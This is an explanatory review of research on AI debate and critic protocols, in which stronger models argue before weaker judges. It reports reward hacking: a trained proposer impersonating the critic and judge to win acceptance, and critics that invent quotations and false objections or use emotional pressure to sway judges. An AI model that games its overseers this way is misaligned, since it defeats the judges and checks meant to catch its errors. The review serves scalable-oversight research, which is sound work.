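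Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts in the three successful pairs, but this understates the change because most of the answers were right. The Qwen judge accepted about 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. The share fell from about 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from about 70% to 47% for Opus.

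The critics helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges that had only become harsher would also have rejected more right answers, but wrongly rejected answers stayed at about 3.5% of all verdicts with Qwen and fell slightly with Gemini and Opus.

Part of debate's advantage comes from the weakness of consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only an answer, 21.0% of its verdicts wrongly rejected a correct grid and 16.0% wrongly accepted an incorrect one. Adding the proposer's explanation cut wrong rejections to 2.5% but raised wrong acceptances to 27.7%. Debate kept the benefit of the explanation and lowered wrong acceptances to 18.5%, still slightly more than with no explanation.

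Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant on the code problems. This extra advocacy did not substitute for criticism. It made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### Rebuttals

In a shorter version of debate, the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening statement but none of the later argument. For the three successful pairs, the shorter version worked as well as the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. On code with the larger Qwen models, it also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

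Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 answers from rejected to accepted and 28 from accepted to rejected. Macro-F1 did not improve, so the judge was responding to the argument without getting better at telling who was right.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory of debate, in which a long exchange narrows a dispute to something the judge can settle. The tasks may explain it, since there is little left to argue about if a critic can name one input on which a program fails. The models tested had also not been trained for debate, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would matter more in training.

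### Two conditions

All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed, so this advantage can't fully explain when a critic helps. Elasky and colleagues instead compare the critic with the judge. They measure how well the critic's agreement and disagreement separate right answers from wrong ones, then subtract the judge's score when it sees only the answer. This critic-judge classification gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairs, slightly negative for gpt-oss, and less than one point for the smaller Qwen pair.

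The judge must also check what the critic says. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and record whether each judge had worked something out for itself. The figures cover correct verdicts only. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in 91 to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When these two judges had only the critic's opening to read, the rates fell to 16% for gpt-oss and 25% for Qwen. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of doing their own work.

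One of the code problems is to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. With three nodes the sum can't be less than 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it reran the sample inputs from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum, and the judge made up its own three-node test, traced the program through it and found the error.

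The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. A judge that treats a critique as testimony may therefore either believe it or dismiss it without checking what the program does.

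A judge told to check an answer may still check it badly. The prompt for the code judges told them to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program themselves. In one debate, both proposer and critic correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them because of a made-up bug, which the line above it in the program prevented. When the researchers removed these instructions, the same judge did better in consultancy, and its gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

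A judge can also err by adopting the proposer's rule and testing the grid against it without asking whether the rule fits the examples. This caused nearly all the wrong acceptances on the logic puzzles, and critics that missed faults usually made the same mistake. A critic helps most when it offers a different rule to compare, which it can do only if it has not already adopted the proposer's.

These two conditions fit the results, but five pairs are too few to establish them. Both held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Stronger models may simply be better at both criticising and judging. The rates of checking also depend on one model's reading of the transcripts, which no person verified.

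### Is the critic a second judge?

If the judge just copied the critic's stance, a better critic would produce better verdicts without the judge doing any judging. The error rates provide a rough test of whether this happens. In the table, the critic makes an error when it agrees with a wrong answer or disagrees with a right one.

| Pair (judge) | Judge's errors, answer only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate |
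|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

In the first three rows, the judge is about as accurate as the critic. On the code problems, it does slightly worse than it would by copying the critic's stance every time. On the logic puzzles, it does slightly better, by one puzzle for Gemini and about three for Opus. These judges appeared to do their own checking. The gpt-oss judge seldom checked, but it evidently did not copy the critic either, because copying would have raised its error rate to about 20%.

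Another experiment suggests that the accuracy comes from the critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen code debates to a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that had played proposer and critic, and also varied the judge's prompt. Across the four combinations of judge and prompt, macro-F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 after consultancy and from 0.83 to 0.85 after debate. With the stronger judge, debate's advantage was only 3.3 points under the original prompt and too small to distinguish from zero under the simpler one.

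Copying would produce that pattern, but so would honest checking. A judge that verifies each objection and finds most of them sound will usually agree with a good critic. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing one judge the critic's reasons without its stance, and another the stance without the reasons. None of the published comparisons did this. If models can tell good answers from bad better than they can explain the difference, as Saunders and colleagues found for summaries, some of the benefit may well come from the stance.

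Whether the judge copies the critic or checks its critique matters little as long as the critic is honest. If the critic is dishonest, a judge that copies it offers no protection, while one that checks may still offer some. On these tasks, one could drop the weak judge and use the critic's stance as the reward, losing almost no accuracy. The reason to keep the judge is that the critic comes from the stronger, less trusted model and may behave differently once training rewards it for winning.

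### Debate without an opponent

The critic in these experiments was free to agree. The prompt for the code problems described the exchange as a collaborative review in which both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed, and both could lose if the critic missed a fault. One objection is that this is a scaffolded grader, meaning a judge with an extra checking step, rather than adversarial debate. The original proposal was about a capable model that argues for a falsehood, and nothing in these experiments encouraged the critic to do that.

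Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is not adversarial, and they intend to train models on both it and the zero-sum kind. They chose this design partly to be fair to the baseline, because a critic that must always object would argue against many correct answers. They describe the resulting critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate.

That is a reasonable way to build a useful critic, but the gains only show how much a weak judge can learn from a stronger model built to give accurate critiques. They provide little evidence about whether the judge could withstand a stronger model built to win the debate.

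Debate's advantage over consultancy appears to be real, although macro-F1 could exaggerate it through its heavier penalty for accepting almost everything. Error rates were also lower with debate than with consultancy, by about 7 points for the Qwen judge and 11 for Gemini and Opus.

The answer key can also be wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to the benchmark. An automated review found quality problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One test required a program to leave three files with identical names in the same folder, which no file system allows. If a critic defends a correct program against such a test and the judge believes the critic, both appear to have made a mistake.

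### People and models as judges

When two debaters must defend opposite answers, a judge can't gain by copying a debater's stance and has to rely on their arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used this kind of debate to compare human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The experiment used pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each defending one statement in at most 100 words per turn. The debater with the false statement argued that a government could not ban aircraft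 that did not yet exist.

Each person read a single debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose between the statements both before and after. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The analysis covered 507 people across all the experiments.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, sixteen changed to the right statement and eighteen changed to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

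The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still not very accurate. They began below the 50% expected from guessing, which left plenty of room to improve, and the 92 judges ended at 57.6% correct, which is not far enough above 50% to rule out chance. People who began with the false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, so most of them still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debate had not covered, but accuracy there was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance.

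The results for model judges are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table shows accuracy when the researchers gave the models no initial belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
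| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already answered accurately before the debates. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than the people were after their improvement. The people therefore had much more to gain from the debaters than most of the models did. Gemma's decline is more worrying, because its answers were fairly accurate at the start and no better than chance at the end.

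To create mistaken model judges, the researchers also told models in the system prompt what to believe about each subject. Half received the true general belief and half the false one. Debate then improved accuracy significantly for GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. It made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Three small open-source models lost 8 to 11 points of accuracy on average after debate, whichever method the researchers used to give them a belief.

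As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 responded in opposite ways to consultancy, which has one speaker, and debate, which has two. After consultancy, accuracy rose from 11% to 21% among judges with the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief. They seem to have moved towards whichever answer the consultant argued for. After debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among judges with the false belief and rose slightly, from 91% to 93%, among those with the true belief. With an argument for each side, the judges moved towards what they already believed.

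In a person, this would look like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief, but the judge model may have been following its prompt. Its instructions were to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably give more weight to either part.

Human judges show this bias without being prompted to, and checking a claim is less useful if they mostly look for reasons to accept it. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia et al., 2025) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods it tested had no overall advantage, though arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In another experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing their own research online,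 even when those answers were incorrect.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might correct one another's prejudices. Carro and colleagues grouped the human verdicts into threes after the fact and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy started slightly higher and rose to 65.3%. Letting people talk to each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% in the discussion groups after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, although confidence rose again.

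In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion encouraged conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Judges who argue with each other are also partly critics, and how many of them disagree with a judge can influence it more than how good their reasons are.

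Panels of seven judges based on different models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so the experiment can't show which of the two differences helped.

In a hybrid protocol, each of 105 participants read a debate and then joined a chat with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants saw the models' arguments and could reply over three short turns, but did not know what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, though neither increase was statistically significant. Each model was instructed to argue for one of the two statements, so the discussion was more like a second debate than a panel of three judges.

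### Correct critiques that change nothing

A critique can also be right and have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems that solve mathematics problems and can retry after a failed answer. The model that ignored the critique was producing the answer, not judging it, but the gap between a good critique and a good outcome is similar.

One study compared two arrangements of gpt-oss-120B models on 4,181 competition problems. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back with criticism. In the group discussion, three models worked on a shared answer. Any of them could revise or reject it, and all three had to approve it before the system could submit it.

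The pipeline's reviewer was the more precise critic. When it warned of an error, there really was one 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the group. (Precision does not count the errors that a reviewer fails to mention.) Yet the pipeline made less use of good criticism:

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
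| Rate of repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |

The group also solved more of the hard problems. On the easiest ones, neither arrangement did much better than a single model with several attempts.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the pipeline's solver take more account of critiques. Requiring it to acknowledge each critique made the final results worse. Putting the reviewer's advice directly into the text the solver was working from helped somewhat but did not close the gap. They treat these results as suggestive because the two arrangements differ in several ways.

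One of those differences, how much control the critic has over the answer, bears directly on the separation of roles. In the group, a critic could change the answer directly or block it by withholding approval, so a high rate of changed answers is partly a result of the rules. The pipeline's reviewer could send an answer back but relied on the solver to act on its advice. Giving critics more control makes their criticism harder to ignore even when it is wrong, as 36% of the group's warnings were.

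## Training a critic to persuade a fixed judge

Most of the critics in the experiments so far were not rewarded according to the verdict. In work that Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the critic is rewarded more whenever the judge rules against the proposer, so training teaches it to say whatever sways the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this would stop the proposer from hacking the judge, and found that it largely did, but that the critic also learned to hack the judge.

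### The training set-up

One model plays both proposer and critic. A weaker, frozen judge votes eight times on each answer, and the two roles split a reward of 1 in proportion to the votes. The problems are competition mathematics, and the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out ones on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeds it.

Debate training never uses the correct answers. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They also trained it on the correct answers to see roughly how much it could learn from perfect supervision.

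For each problem, the training program randomly selects either the solution or the critique to train. For a solution, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and votes. For a critique, the model writes several critiques of one fixed solution. About half the data therefore trains each role, but all of it updates the same weights.

The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning. The judge is also warned that the critic has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was false under the honest-broker prompt, where the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it described the trained critic's behavior fairly well.

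### Hacking without a critic

When the judge worked alone, its rewards kept rising while its MCC declined steadily and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer's prompt mentioned an opponent who would examine the solution. This version had no opponent, but the trained proposer began to write lines for both the opponent and the judge.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. It counted the possible sets of earlier letters left on the pile and answered 2⁷, or 128.

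But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704 orders. In its solution, the proposer then said that the critic could find no flaws, that the judge would follow easily and that this was an "easy win". The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

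This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways of protecting the judge without a critic. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined more quickly.

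### How much debate helped

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45.

This figure is based on an improvement of about 2 percentage points, so small errors in the accuracies change it a lot. If debate's accuracy were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share recovered would be 23%. The accuracy for correct answers also comes from a single training run.

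The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, and describes this figure as overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt as independent, but the model attempts the same problem several times, and its success depends mostly on how hard the problem is. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems and always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, but treating the 1,000 attempts as independent gives 1.4. The calculation also pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, which hides any differences between runs.

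Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after the peak. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy peaks, so a training method that doesn't decline afterwards is more useful than one that peaks 2 points higher.

The proposer learned more slowly with debate, which weakens the comparison. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, to a quarter of its value. Only about half the data trained the proposer to write solutions. Some of the hacking that debate seemed to prevent could therefore have only been delayed, and the paper includes no judge-alone run slowed down to match.

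Some indirect evidence counts against this explanation. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics from different points in training and found that win rates changed little after the first 40% of training. A proposer that was still learning the baseline's tricks would probably have kept improving against earlier critics. A slower baseline would have been a better test.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

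To make the judge more dependent on the debate, Kenton and colleagues removed its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge deteriorated fastest when it worked alone, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critique. Validation accuracy followed the same order, with the judge working alone scoring lowest.

The proposer trained with the weakened judge and the extra reply was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no extra reply. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals made no difference to their more capable judges.

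Here too, slower learning could explain the order of the results by simply delaying the hacking. All the data trains solutions when the judge works alone, compared with about half when there is a critic and about a third when there is also a reply. But the transcripts suggest that the reply did contribute something, because the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had one.

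The arguments in these debates were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The weakened judge was easily swayed. Most of the critic's valid objections were about copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it used bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own.

In one of these debates, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at how the proposer had calculated a derivative, but did not allege an error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct. The judge accepted the answer, which was right. Without the reply, the judge would have had to check the derivative on its own, in fewer than 50 words.

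### What the reward taught the critic

The critic in the main experiment started with one of two prompts. One instructed it to act as an honest broker, and the other to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was correct. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way under both prompts.

Honesty disappeared because the rewards favored objecting. The critic earns little or nothing for confirming a correct solution, but it earns 0.125 for a trivial objection that wins a single vote. The trained critic complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These complaints rarely won a majority but sometimes won a vote or two.

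In one debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error" and described a contradiction that did not exist. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The critic's prompt had included the quoted phrase to discourage trivial complaints, but after training, the phrase made a false objection sound serious.

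The critic also made good objections. In one case, a proposer looking for the smallest value of an expression found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that it couldn't. The judge confirmed this after a long calculation and ruled the answer wrong.

The judge never found the correct minimum in that debate. It inferred that the answer was wrong because a step was wrong. This inference is usually correct but not strictly valid, since the earlier solution reached 60 by luck despite a wrong step. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty with judging final answers. After spotting a flawed step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right, which reduces the benefit of having a critic locate the flaw.

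#### Word limits

These results depend on limiting how much the critic can write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every round by writing at length, and according to the post by Kenton and colleagues that accompanied the paper, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore penalized the critic for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

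The critic never produced a score and had no vote, yet without a limit on the length of its critiques, it effectively decided the outcome. The limit does not stop the critic from finding subtle errors, because its private reasoning can be any length, but it may leave too little room to explain them. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players in some way.

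#### Does it matter if the critic lies?

The post argues that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because users of the trained model see only the proposer's first answer and the developers discard the rest of the debate. It compares the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The protocol can still succeed if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate.

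The proposer and critic share all their weights, so rewarding the critic for a successful lie also changes the model that users receive. According to the post, a model rewarded for cheating in one situation may learn to cheat more generally, and this is the main reason to prevent reward hacking. The same could happen with a critic rewarded for inventing quotations. Late in debate training, the proposer did not show the baseline's hacking behaviour, which is reassuring, but the experiments measured only its mathematics and not its honesty elsewhere. Separate weights would reduce the risk but require twice as much memory.

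In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the players to mislead the judge. A proposer told to give convincing wrong answers was inaccurate at first, but it stopped giving them and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A critic told to deceive the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because invented errors earned rewards while the proposer's wrong answers lost them. The judge performed worse with the deceptive critic, but the proposer's accuracy still improved by about as much as with the usual critic.

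### Knowing, explaining and convincing

The trained critic's reward stopped rising quite early, so Kenton and colleagues used the side experiment mentioned earlier to check whether the model was capable of more. They trained the critic against a frozen proposer, either to classify solutions or to lead the frozen judge to the correct verdict.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems outside the training set, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The two sets of rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the critic failed to convey much of what it could find out to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to persuasion.

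A judge that rarely changes its verdict in response to critiques would slow the critic's learning, because reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward. If several critiques of a solution all lead to the same verdict, they all receive the same reward, so training cannot favor the best one. A critic rewarded for its own classification avoids this problem because changing its answer always changes its reward.

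Another likely reason is that tricks pay much better in ordinary debate. Suppose a trick makes the judge 10 percentage points more likely to reject any answer, and 70% of answers are right. A debate critic can use it every time and gain an average of 0.10. For a critic paid for correct verdicts, using it every time brings a loss of 0.04, because

0.3 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.04.

This critic can still profit by using the trick only on answers that it believes are wrong. If it is right about 85% of the answers of each kind, the gain is

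0.3 × 0.85 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015,

or less than a sixth of what the debate critic gets. It also has to learn to judge answers and to sway the judge at the same time. So the slow progress does not necessarily mean that the truth is hard to argue for. The reward for truth may simply give the critic less to learn from at each step.

The experiment also does not measure whether the critic can explain an error it has detected. A critic that correctly calls an answer wrong may not be able to say which step failed, as Saunders and colleagues suspected of models that ranked summaries well. A more open-minded judge would not help in that case, but if the critic explains the error correctly and the judge ignores it, the judge is the problem. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the critiques from this experiment, so it isn't known which happened more often. Checking whether each critique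 named a real error would be a good start.

The result affects how far the roles can be separated, because the critic that learned well was trained as a second judge. If its classifications are better than the frozen judge's verdicts, a developer will be tempted to use them in place of those verdicts, as with the critic's stance in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. But training that critic required correct answers, and a developer who had those would have little need for either judge.

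### When the judge rejects nearly everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen3-30B model as both proposer and critic. That experiment also used competition mathematics, and its main comparison used a much weaker judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The proposer's answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse.

In the longer of its two debate formats, the judge's performance fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. It sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when an untrained copy of the Qwen model was the judge.

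A proposer can still learn from such a judge, again because training compares several attempts at the same problem. In the following example, 80 of 100 answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic hacks the judge | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 84% | 0.50 |
| After | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 43% | 0.23 |

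The judge has become less accurate than a coin toss, but a right answer is still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. The proposer therefore gets a weaker training signal that still favors right answers. The baseline's proposer hacked the judge in a more harmful way, by making its wrong answers as acceptable as its right ones, which removed the difference in reward between them.

A critic can also remove the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by winning almost every round, since both then earn close to zero. This would explain why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits but kept rising in the Qwen experiment, where the critic was also hacking the judge but was not winning almost every round.

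The results come from only one run of each version. With the Llama judge, debate did better than the judge alone and worse than training on correct answers, but with the Qwen judge the methods' results were hard to distinguish. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the experiment restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from learning to work within that limit.

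The critic in the Qwen experiment had the last word, which made a late attack hard to resist. The critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's standard version. The post describes this as an advantage, since the critic can adapt to the solution while the proposer has to prepare for any critique. It also describes a benefit of this order, which is that a solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing to survive. However, a good solution that is hard to explain briefly may not survive.

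### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the protocol or from the training settings. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate results in 2026, used best-of-N instead. The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring answer from a random sample of N. Increasing N imitates more training, although the model never changes.

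If there are N answers ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), and the researchers draw n of them with replacement, the chance of keeping the answer with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Reversing the ranking, so that the critiques most damaging to the proposer rank highest, gives a stronger critic with the same formula. Arcadia Alignment could therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, which is hard to do when one model trains in both roles.

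Suppose the judge scores one right and one wrong solution as follows:

| | No critique | Average over many critiques | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the proposer would learn to give the wrong solution. Ordinary critiques are enough to make the right solution win, and the most damaging critique only widens its lead.

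Arcadia Alignment found something close to this pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 logic puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean, and a smaller Qwen model was the main judge. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three tasks.

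A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs. The group also gave the proposer as much extra thinking as the longest debate had used. This worked better than debate on formal proofs, but debate still did better on programming and logic, so extra computation alone does not explain its advantage there.

#### Limits of the null result

Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on strengthening the critic inconclusive. Each question required more than 50,000 model responses and cost about $500, so the sample was small. Selecting only the most damaging critiques also makes the estimates noisier, and a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The group suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one, and the proposer did not clearly learn this in the experiment.

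The ordinary critic was also stronger than it sounds, because its score for each solution was an average over 50 critiques, whereas Google DeepMind's judge saw one critique of each solution. A follow-up analysis posted with the study tested the two effects separately and found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a reply. A developer could get the benefit of averaging without training a critic, by showing the judge several critiques separately and averaging the verdicts.

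Results also varied between questions in ways the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics did improve the proposer's accuracy, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to the critics finding inputs that make a program fail. On another problem, no critic could find such an input, and choosing the most persuasive critique made the proposer less accurate.

One of the study's examples shows that a critique's persuasiveness may have little to do with its correctness. The task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposer's formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked for this case. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the correct number was 4, and the judge's estimate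 fell to zero.

Both critiques gave the wrong number. The correct number is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four more, on average, to reach the other. The stronger critique correctly identified a case where the formula fails, but its calculation was wrong. The study counts it as a successful counterexample. Best-of-N would favour the critique just as strongly if the formula had correctly given 5 and the critic had made the same mistake.

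Best-of-N is also limited in a more basic way as a stand-in for training, because it only selects among things the model already writes, one question at a time. It cannot show what happens when a model learns a trick and applies it everywhere. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks generalize easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, generalization to new problems got much worse for training on correct answers, but less so for training to please the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a critic that learns to write in capital letters can do so about any solution, and a best-of-N experiment would largely miss this.

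### Does the critic need to train with the proposer?

| | Kenton and colleagues | The Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained in both roles | One Qwen3-30B model, trained in both roles | Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained, with best-of-N selection |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, a one-word verdict |
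| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, logic puzzles, formal proofs |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn | One to three paragraphs |
| May the critic concede? | Yes under one prompt, but training discouraged it | Yes, but training discouraged it | No |
| Effect on the proposer | Higher peak accuracy and no later decline | Higher accuracy than with the judge alone | Usually higher accuracy, whether or not the critic was strengthened |
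| Effect on the judge | Stable for much longer | Rejected more and more correct answers | Not the focus of the study |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must be trained along with the proposer, because in their preliminary experiments a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a frozen critic provided most of the benefit. Differences between the experiments could explain this apparent conflict.

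In theory, a frozen critic and a frozen judge together are a more elaborate fixed judge. The post argues that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws. A proposer could learn which mistakes the critic misses, just as it learns which arguments persuade the judge. A critic that keeps training can adapt to the new mistakes.

Other research supports this for critics with different rewards. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that critics that kept changing worked better than fixed ones for factual writing and code. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al.) argues that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the model it criticises starts making different mistakes. Critics rewarded by outside checks, discussed in the next section, have less to gain from fooling a judge.

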